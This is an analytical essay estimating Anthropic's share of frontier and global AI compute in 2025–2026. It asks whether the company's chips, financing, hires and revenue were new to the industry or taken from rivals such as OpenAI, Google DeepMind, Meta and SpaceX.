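Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, but its AI lab, DeepMind, probably uses less than half of it. Of the about 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million were installed and running. Google's parent company says that around half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic, and also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, which comes to 46 percent of Google's running compute, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

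The last two percentages are largely guesses. DeepMind's share of Google's compute could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and was running about 1.7 million of them, but it uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Epoch AI assigns about half of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range from 33 to 81 percent, and adds a small amount of rented capacity. It calls its assumption about the split "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

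Even so, uncertainty about Anthropic's compute affects its estimated share more than uncertainty about DeepMind's does. Anthropic's share rises from 15 to 26 percent as the estimate of its compute goes from the bottom of its range to the top, but falls only from 21 to 17 percent when DeepMind's estimate does the same.

The comparison is also less exact because Epoch AI's figures probably count cloud compute differently for Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and the figure for Anthropic includes that compute because Anthropic pays for it. The figure for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25 percent and lower Anthropic's share of the five companies' compute to 18 percent.

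### Anthropic's share of the world's AI compute

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The median estimate of Anthropic's compute is 7 percent of the larger total and 10 percent of the smaller one. Because Anthropic's compute is uncertain, its share could be between 5 and 14 percent.

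Epoch AI concluded in May that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Its September figures are consistent with that, since the developers' combined 6.1 million is 38 percent of 16 million. With a six-month delay, the total would be 12 million, of which 6.1 million is 51 percent, but Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. Adjusting their figures for the delay lowers the five developers' share to about 47 percent.

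The rest of the world's AI compute probably runs smaller developers' language models, freely downloadable models, and systems that recommend content, make images, control robots and do biology. Frontier developers' compute can therefore grow faster than the industry's total for a while, as they use a larger share of the chips. In an example from Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than chip production allows.

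### How fast Anthropic's compute is growing

Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for Epoch AI. If both rates continue, Anthropic's spending as a percentage of OpenAI's will grow by a third each year, from 42 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in 2026.

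The figures for 2026 fit this trend so far. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months, compared with $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year will be $28.7 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's total would be 57 percent of that.

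The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

Anthropic's spending on compute, however, has probably grown faster recently than the amount of compute it uses. Its compute bill almost tripled in two quarters, from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that half of the third-quarter bill went on short-term commitments, which the company says cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts.

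SpaceX's deal with another customer, Google, suggests how large the premium could be. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. Epoch AI presumes that these chips equal about 280,000 H100s, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. For Meta's long-term contracts of 2025, Epoch AI assumes about $1.34. If Anthropic's short-term compute also cost around three times as much as its long-term compute, then what it bought for $9.9 billion would have cost $6.5 billion at long-term prices. If the premium was 50 percent, it would have cost $8.2 billion at long-term prices.

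Anthropic expects the premium to shrink. It plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases chips and has partners run them in dedicated data centres (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If that works, its compute could for a time grow faster than its spending.

### Contracted, delivered and used capacity in late 2026

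Anthropic's stock-market filings give the newest totals for contracted capacity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on 26 October, left the total commitment blank, which is one reason outsiders arrived at different sums. The first amendment, on 2 November, put the total at about $895.4 billion. A further amendment on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

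Only $70.7 billion of this, less than 8 percent, is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half is due after 2030. If Anthropic's compute spending continued to quadruple each year, it would total roughly $100 billion over those 12 months. Its existing contracts would cover about 70 percent of that.

Anthropic's compute contracts have grown much faster than the compute it uses. Global Data Center Hub reports that its minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, while leases that had not yet started grew more than sixfold. Anthropic typically buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so most of what it ordered in autumn 2026 will affect models it trains in late 2027 or 2028.

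Delivered capacity is what suppliers have installed and Anthropic can run models on. Two additions in the first half of 2026 are fairly well documented. Colossus 1, a data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, added about 280,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, and the Indiana campus added about 200,000 more. Adding these to the end-of-2025 estimate gives a total of about 1.7 million by the middle of 2026. That total leaves out the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rents and any new capacity from Google, Microsoft or the cloud company CoreWeave.

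Some outside forecasters expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI thinks this would mean that each company's computing power had roughly quadrupled in a year. Anthropic would then have nearly 5 million H100-equivalents. If the world's capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3, Anthropic's share would have risen from about 7 percent to 10 or 11 percent. The forecasts give the two companies roughly equal electrical power, but Anthropic spends much less on compute than OpenAI, so at least one of these comparisons may be misleading.

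It is harder to know how much of the delivered capacity Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's estimates count all chips available to the developer as "used", including idle ones. Anthropic probably leaves few chips idle for lack of work. According to its prospectus, it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can meet.

### Research and inference

Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's. If each company divided its chips in the same proportions as its spending, Anthropic had about 720,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had about 870,000. Anthropic would then have had 82 percent as much research compute as OpenAI, although it had only 68 percent as much compute overall.

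The gap looks wider in dollars, because OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute, nearly twice Anthropic's $4.1 billion. The two methods disagree for the same reasons the power and spending estimates do. Anthropic's research compute could reasonably have been between half and four-fifths of OpenAI's.

Epoch AI has only weak evidence about DeepMind's compute. Google's parent company reported $16.8 billion of 2025 spending under a heading that mostly covers shared AI research, which suggests DeepMind had roughly a million H100-equivalents for research. By these estimates, Anthropic had about 28 percent of the three companies' research compute and 26 percent of their total compute.

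The two shares are close in that comparison, but they can differ. Suppose a developer has a fifth of the industry's compute. If it uses 60 percent of its compute for research while everyone else uses 40 percent, it has 27 percent of the research compute. If those percentages are reversed, it has 14 percent. A company that signs up many new users could double its total compute to serve them without running any more experiments.

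Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, so it spent more on research compute in those six months than in all of 2025.

Not all research compute goes to frontier research. DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs also do basic research, and Epoch AI is unsure how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's ordinary products. Even at a company that builds little besides language models, most research compute may go to experiments rather than the final training run, as Epoch AI found at OpenAI in 2024. More research compute therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger model.

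Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate. When an Anthropic researcher has Claude write the code for an experiment, the chips are running inference for research. Such use is growing quickly across the industry. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

Anthropic can't easily switch some of its inference compute to research. Serving Claude through other companies' cloud services used roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and Anthropic may not control those chips.

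Another limitation of H100-equivalents is that they measure only peak arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, which means newer chips have improved more at running agents than at peak arithmetic. Two developers with the same total of H100-equivalents can therefore differ in how much agent work they can run for customers or their own researchers.

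### The resources at stake

If Anthropic had stayed small, its rivals could have gained at most the compute it had. At the end of 2025, that was 1.19 million H100-equivalents, which would have increased the other four developers' combined compute by 24 percent. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling every year, and at that rate a 24 percent increase takes about two months. With the low and high ends of the range for Anthropic's compute instead of the median, it takes between one and a half and two and a half months. If OpenAI alone had received all of Anthropic's compute, it would have had 68 percent more, or about four and a half months of growth.

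These are months of growth in compute, and the effect on AI progress could be smaller or larger. Extra chips might help a rival only a little if it is short of good ideas, and more if its researchers were waiting for chips.

The share can't show whether those chips would have existed without Anthropic, or whether frontier developers would have used them, because equally powerful chips add the same amount to it either way. Amazon built the Indiana campus for Anthropic, and might have built less without such a customer. SpaceX built Colossus 1 for its own models, and it was already running when Anthropic rented it.

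## Whether the chips, money and staff would have gone to rivals

When Anthropic orders a gigawatt of computing power, suppliers may build an extra gigawatt, or other users may get less. Usually both happen to some degree. The same is true of the money Anthropic raises and the people it hires. Rivals lose out only when supply can't grow enough and they, rather than other users, get less.

### What limited the supply of chips in 2026

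AI developers wanted more computing power in 2026 than suppliers could provide, and suppliers couldn't expand quickly. One reason was chip packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory closely enough for data to flow at full speed. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this work for advanced AI chips. Another reason was the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Only three companies make it in large quantities, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

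Finished chips then need a building with enough electricity. In its study of how Anthropic finances its data centres, Epoch AI says usable sites are scarce because each needs a large grid connection, permits, electrical equipment and a developer who can manage construction.

The limits on packaging and memory affect every main type of chip. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their own chips, but TSMC manufactures for all three. An extra Amazon chip for Anthropic can therefore mean one fewer Nvidia chip for somebody else.

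In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. The large cloud companies were planning to increase their capital spending by about 70 percent, about the same rate as the year before. The surge in demand had raised prices but had not yet made these companies build much faster. Long planning times explain part of the delay. According to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead.

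### How much of a large order is new supply

Economists use elasticities to measure how much suppliers and buyers respond to price changes. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, written here as a positive number, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent.

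Suppose a new buyer places an order that is small compared with the whole market. At the old price, buyers now want more than suppliers offer, so the price rises until the two match. For each 1 percent rise, suppliers add output in proportion to the supply elasticity, and other buyers give up purchases in proportion to the demand elasticity. Together, the extra output and the purchases given up must equal the new order, so:

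**Share of the order met by new supply = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

New supply meets part of Anthropic's order, and the rest comes from other users. Suppose Anthropic orders one gigawatt, the supply elasticity is 0.3 and the demand elasticity is 1. New supply then meets 0.3 ÷ 1.3 of the order, or about 0.23 gigawatts, and other users give up the remaining 0.77. If rival frontier developers bear 40 percent of that loss, they lose about 0.31 gigawatts, and frontier developers as a group, including Anthropic, still gain about 0.69.

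The table repeats the calculation, in gigawatts, with other supply elasticities. None of these elasticities is an estimate of the real market.

| Supply elasticity | New supply | Taken from other users | Lost by rivals | Net gain for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Even when chip supply is completely fixed, frontier developers together gain 0.6 gigawatts of computing power, because most of what Anthropic takes comes from ordinary cloud users. People who argue that Anthropic only redistributes computing power often point to the limited supply of chips, but they also need to show that the chips would otherwise have gone to other frontier developers.

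The 40 percent is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. By Epoch AI's estimates, the other four large American developers had between 33 and 41 percent of the working AI compute that Anthropic didn't use at the end of 2025. If all users gave up compute in proportion to what they had, these rivals would bear about that share of the loss. Their share might be smaller, because a well-funded developer is more willing than a bank to pay a higher price, or larger, because they buy so much of the newest capacity.

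If Anthropic's whole 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 had displaced other users at the rate implied by a supply elasticity of 0.3, the other four developers would have lost about 366,000, or 7 percent of what they had. At OpenAI's growth rate, that is about 19 days of growth in compute, compared with about 8 days if the elasticity were 2. If OpenAI alone had borne the four developers' loss in the 0.3 case, it would have been about seven weeks behind in compute.

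The supply elasticity also depends on how long suppliers have to respond. It is close to zero for capacity that Anthropic needs next month and much higher for capacity it orders for 2029. A few owners negotiate most large contracts privately, but the formula assumes a single market in which anyone can buy at the going price. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. How those owners would otherwise have used the capacity matters more than the market's average response.

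### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon probably made many more Trainium chips because of Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* says Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner, and that the two companies worked together throughout 2025 on Project Rainier, a cluster of a million chips. Developers have to adapt their software to use Trainium instead of Nvidia's chips, so few others could have taken over a cluster of that size at short notice, and Amazon would have had less reason to build it without Anthropic.

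The million chips may not all have added to the world's supply, because if Amazon had ordered fewer Trainiums, TSMC and the memory makers could have sold some of the freed capacity to Nvidia, whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX. The project's buildings and grid connections in Indiana are more likely to be additional, at least in the short run.

The argument is weaker for Amazon's later capacity. OpenAI signed its own agreement with Amazon in February 2026, two months before Anthropic ordered up to 5 gigawatts more, so Amazon could have offered OpenAI some of the same sites. But the new Anthropic agreement lasts ten years, which gives Amazon and its suppliers time to expand.

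### Google's TPUs

Google sells chips to Anthropic and also competes with it through its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. If Anthropic's growth held back any rival by taking chips the rival would otherwise have used, the effect should be easiest to see at Google DeepMind.

In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, with well over a gigawatt coming online in 2026. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has since estimated, in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), that the TPUs Google sells directly to Anthropic account for more than 20 percent of all TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027. That excludes the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic rents through Google's cloud service.

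If Google had made the same number of TPUs and divided that 20 percent among its internal users and cloud customers in the same proportions as the rest, each of them, including DeepMind, would have received 25 percent more new TPUs, but Google might have made fewer.

The timing suggests that Anthropic's orders did little to increase TPU production in 2026. If Google plans two to three years ahead, it had settled much of its 2026 capacity before the October 2025 announcement, although it may have planned for customers like Anthropic without knowing which ones. The April 2026 agreement leaves more time for production to increase, since Broadcom will supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity between 2027 and 2031, according to inter.capital.

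Anthropic's orders also brought in money from outside Google. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps design the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Google makes a similar promise about the rent on the data centres. Epoch AI notes that the lenders financed the data centres before they were built, relying on the rent that Anthropic's use would produce.

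The data-centre sites may be partly new to AI as well. Three of the companies developing them, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, began as bitcoin miners, which also need large grid connections. Using a connection for AI takes nothing from other AI developers if it would otherwise have powered mining, but if not, OpenAI or Meta might have wanted the site.

Plenty of evidence shows that Google's researchers were short of chips. A Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes researchers who felt they were losing computing power to paying customers. Andrew Dai, a researcher who wanted to improve how AI understands images, concluded that Google wouldn't have enough compute for the project and left to start a company. The Decoder relays a CNBC report that many DeepMind researchers were frustrated by their limited access to TPUs while Google was selling the same chips to rivals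 such as Anthropic. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shortage also affected customers, with Google limiting Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity.

It is less clear whether Anthropic caused the shortage or whether the shortage hurt Google's frontier models. Pichai said in October 2026 that DeepMind's frontier research gets computing capacity first, even when this limits Google's cloud sales. Google was also short of capacity before it made its largest sales to Anthropic. According to Dai, Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because a large Gemini training run in 2024 needed their chips.

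Both accounts can be true. Several of the researchers in the Bloomberg article say chips went first to Gemini and other high-priority work, while experimental projects waited. Selling TPUs to Anthropic would then have mostly held back Google's exploratory research, with little immediate effect on its best model. The sale could still hurt Google later if one of those projects would have produced the next important idea.

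Kan and colleagues argue that Google did much more damage to itself. In August 2026 they wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, partly because Google had sold a lot of computing power on long contracts and couldn't take it back for research. They put its chance of returning to the top at practically zero. Google's later release of Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models, counts against that forecast. But their explanation would also mean that the sales did less to slow the frontier. If Google was using its chips as badly as they thought, moving them to a more effective developer would have brought new capabilities sooner, even with no increase in chip production.

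### The SpaceX agreement

SpaceX owns a rival AI laboratory, yet it has rented Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another. Anthropic needed capacity urgently. Amodei said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage were growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

SpaceX had finished building Colossus 1 before Anthropic arrived, so Anthropic's demand for it added virtually no computing capacity. Whether a rival lost anything depends on what SpaceX would otherwise have done with it. SpaceX's own laboratory seems to have lost little. A report by the financial company Mirae Asset, cited by Tom's Hardware, describes Colossus 1 as in effect a retired first-generation asset. It combines several generations of hardware, which makes large training runs awkward, and SpaceX had moved its main training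 work to the newer Colossus 2.

But other AI developers wanted the machines. In May, American securities regulators asked SpaceX why it had not published its contracts with Anthropic. Its lawyers answered that frontier computing power was so scarce that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or that SpaceX could use it for its own models. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX had a reason to make replacing Anthropic sound easy, because this helped it argue that its business didn't depend on Anthropic.

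SpaceX's later contracts support the claim that it would have found other customers for the chips. Google signed one. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open models, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029. If Anthropic had not rented Colossus 1, Google might have rented it several months before its own agreement began. If so, and with supply fixed, Anthropic's gain could have been almost entirely Google's loss.

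The rest of the capacity is harder to judge. By June, the agreements covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, roughly 100,000 more than Colossus 1 held. The extra chips were at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, according to the filing Willison quoted. Those chips were suitable for SpaceX's own frontier work, so renting them out could have directly slowed Grok's development.

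SpaceX initially kept the option of taking the chips back. In May, Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. By October, however, SpaceX had agreed to contracts that neither side could cancel before early 2027. It had also agreed to supply much more capacity, and Anthropic's payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December. A company that badly needed those chips for its own models would probably not have made these commitments.

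SpaceX also gets money that it can spend on AI. Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). That comes to about $5 billion. SpaceX's AI revenue that quarter was $7.6 billion, nearly triple the earlier figure, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Anthropic therefore provided about two-thirds of the revenue of a rival's AI business, which made a profit for the first time.

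At $50 billion per gigawatt, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about three-quarters of a gigawatt of new capacity each year. SpaceX has other bills, so the real amount is smaller. But it was already planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. By renting chips from SpaceX, Anthropic may have left SpaceX's own laboratory with fewer in 2026 while helping to pay for more in 2027.

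### Whether investors had to choose

Anthropic raised $81.31 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the most any company has raised in one. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) reports that the company increased the size of the sale by about 19 percent and still priced the shares at $83, above its target range. They closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and at $106.45 on 30 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors were evidently willing to put in more than Anthropic asked for.

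Investors had also been giving large sums to Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May. SpaceX's share sale in June was the largest on record until Anthropic's. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. If Anthropic was using up a fixed pool of money, its rivals should have had trouble raising money, but the largest ones did not.

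Some investors back several competitors. Google, which also funds DeepMind, has agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to use the arrangement that finances Anthropic's TPU racks to support more than 20 gigawatts for several laboratories, including OpenAI, through 2028. Anthropic's first deal could make OpenAI's later ones cheaper by giving lenders contracts to copy and a payment record to study.

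Lenders committed $34.5 billion in that deal. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of it, most of which carried 5.75 percent interest. Lenders supplied the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5 percent, so they were willing to risk money on Anthropic itself. Much of the financing dates from before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. Epoch AI concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing power.

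Smaller companies had a harder time raising money. Musk wrote in the autumn of 2026 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial income outside AI data centres. He was arguing that SpaceX was a safer borrower than its competitors, so he may have been exaggerating. But FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also lowered its forecasts for several AI start-ups because finance was tightening. Lenders may have been choosing large laboratories over small ones, or just becoming more cautious about AI.

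If Anthropic drew money away from these smaller companies, the direct effect on the frontier was probably small, since few of them are close to it. The indirect effect could be larger, because some of the companies that build data centres and rent them to frontier developers struggle to borrow. Tighter credit for them now would mean less computing power for everyone later.

Buying shares also differs from buying chips, because an investor who sells Alphabet shares to buy Anthropic's takes no cash out of Google. Another investor buys the Alphabet shares. Google is worse off only if its share price falls and it then wants to sell new shares. Even that would be a minor problem, because Google pays for most of its computing power from its own profits. OpenAI depends much more on new investment, so it would be hurt more if investors decided they already owned enough of the AI industry.

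The supply of chips also limits what Anthropic can buy with new money. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the proceeds of its share sale would cover the full cost of about 1.6 gigawatts. If suppliers can't expand production, Anthropic can get more chips only by outbidding other users, and some of the money will go into higher prices. The effect on rivals then depends on the same elasticities as before. The money arrived too late to have contributed to any model released by the end of November 2026.

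### Where the staff came from and where else they could have gone

Anthropic has hired many people directly from its closest rivals. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks people's careers, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. These ratios don't show how many people moved, and they predate most of Anthropic's growth. But they suggest that Anthropic's hiring took more from rivals than its use of chips did, at least per person or chip, because a smaller share of the staff came from outside the frontier labs.

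Anthropic is also hiring people who build data centres. Udinmwen (2026), in *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic*, reports that Google's head of data-centre design left for Anthropic, following other infrastructure specialists. Such experienced specialists are scarce, and Google needs them to expand its own capacity. But they may help Anthropic develop sites that nobody would otherwise have built, which would add computing power despite Google's loss of staff.

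Many prominent researchers who left Google went to companies other than Anthropic. Noam Shazeer moved to OpenAI, though Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals left to found Discovery Loop. Earlier, Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin had founded Reflection AI, and Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini had founded Ricursive Intelligence. Google would have had trouble keeping its staff even if Anthropic had stayed small.

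The effect of Anthropic's hiring on the frontier also depends on what its hires would otherwise have done. If someone would have stayed at OpenAI, hiring them takes a researcher from a close rival. If they would have started a company with a narrower aim, as Dai did, hiring them adds to the number of people working on frontier models. Public data on job moves shows where people came from but not what they would otherwise have done, so it can't distinguish these cases.

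Anthropic may also have caused Google to lose staff whom Anthropic didn't hire, by buying TPUs that those staff wanted. Accounts of why researchers left repeatedly mention a shortage of computing power. In the best-documented case, however, the shortage isn't attributed to Anthropic. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that before leaving, Shazeer told a team that Google had cut its computing power in favour of another project. The Decoder also mentions Google's bureaucracy as a reason for departures.

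If Anthropic had stayed small, its staff and investors would have needed computing power to build another company like it. New laboratories can get some. Goldie told Bloomberg that Ricursive, which had raised $335 million, had found about as much computing power as Google had offered her to stay. Google became a founding investor in Discovery Loop, and reports said it would supply the company's computing power for at least a year.

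The start-ups Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab have far less computing power than Anthropic. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection AI has 0.08 to 0.12 gigawatts under its two main contracts. Its median forecast for Thinking Machines Lab is 0.7 gigawatts by the end of 2028, half of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, even though Thinking Machines Lab has a partnership with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt. If people and money hadn't gone to Anthropic after 2024, they would more likely have strengthened OpenAI, Google or Meta, or spread across many small companies, than produced another developer of Anthropic's size.

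## Whether Anthropic's revenue is new or taken from rivals

Revenue affects how fast frontier AI advances because developers spend it on computing power and rising sales persuade investors to pay for more. Frontier developers together can afford more research if Claude brought new spending into the industry, but if Anthropic made sales that OpenAI or Google would otherwise have made, its research budget grew partly at their expense.

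In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers. That left most of the money for research, staff and other costs. Anthropic said it earned more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, but its figures for the whole first half work out to less than two.

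Anthropic also orders compute long before it arrives, so its orders depend on the revenue it expects. It told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Most of its customers make no such commitment, and many can cut their usage or leave at short notice.

OpenAI's spending depends less directly on its sales. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI therefore spent roughly twice its revenue, and investors covered the difference. If it loses a billion dollars of sales to Anthropic, its compute budget need not fall by as much, unless the loss also discourages investors.

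### How the two companies' revenue grew

AI companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The table gives run rates in billions of dollars, as each company calculates them. Most of the figures come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The first four OpenAI figures are approximate because they are the combined total minus Anthropic's run rate.

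| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Start of 2025 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Start of 2026 | 9 | 21 |
| Around the start of April 2026 | 30 | 25 |
| Around the start of August 2026 | 65 | More than 40 |
| Around the end of September 2026 | 71 | 50 |

Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October. The company calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*), so one strong month can raise it a lot. Its actual third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, up from $1.38 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

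Before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each company's revenue run rate from the point where it first reached $1 billion. Anthropic's was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. At those rates, Anthropic would have caught up in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90 percent interval from February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, which would have delayed that to December 2026.

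By the companies' own figures, Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's around the start of April, about four months earlier and at a lower level than in the central forecast. Anthropic's growth had sped up instead of slowing down. But the two companies count revenue differently, in a way that favours Anthropic.

### The accounting difference

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell some of their AI through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of some sales through partners. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, writes that both methods comply with American accounting rules. They reflect different views of which company controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the product.

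OpenAI's run rate in early October was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's method. Anthropic's run rate was $71 billion at the end of September, so the two companies were almost level when measured the same way.

The date when Anthropic overtook OpenAI also changes. If Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's figure by 40 percent throughout the year, OpenAI had about $35 billion at the start of April and was still ahead. By the start of August, OpenAI had about $56 billion and Anthropic had $65 billion, so Anthropic would have taken the lead between those dates, which is closer to Epoch AI's forecast. The 40 percent is an assumption for any date before the autumn, because OpenAI's mix of direct and partner sales may have changed.

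Anthropic's method counts the cloud provider's cut as revenue, so it is better for comparing how much customers spend on each company's models. OpenAI's leaves out that cut, which neither company can spend on chips, so it is closer to how much money a developer has left for research.

### Market growth and gains in share

Anthropic's new revenue came partly from growth in the whole market and partly from its larger share of that market. The table shows Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales in billions of dollars a year, both counted by Anthropic's method, which is again assumed to add 40 percent to OpenAI's figure for the start of 2026.

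| | Start of 2026 | End of September 2026 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 71 | 62 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 70 | 41 |
| Both | 38 | 141 | 103 |
| Anthropic's share | 23.7% | 50.4% | |

The calculation splits Anthropic's added revenue in two:

**Revenue added = (old share × market growth) + (gain in share × new market size)**

If Anthropic had kept its 23.7 percent share of the market, it would have gained about $24 billion of the market's $103 billion in growth and reached $33 billion. It reached $71 billion instead. The extra $38 billion, about 61 percent of what it added, came from its gain in share.

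Without the accounting correction, the company's own figures give almost the same split for the period from the start of 2026 to August. The choice of starting date affects the split more than the correction does. Measured from the start of 2025, when Anthropic had only 15 percent of the combined revenue, its gain in share accounts for about three-quarters of the revenue it added.

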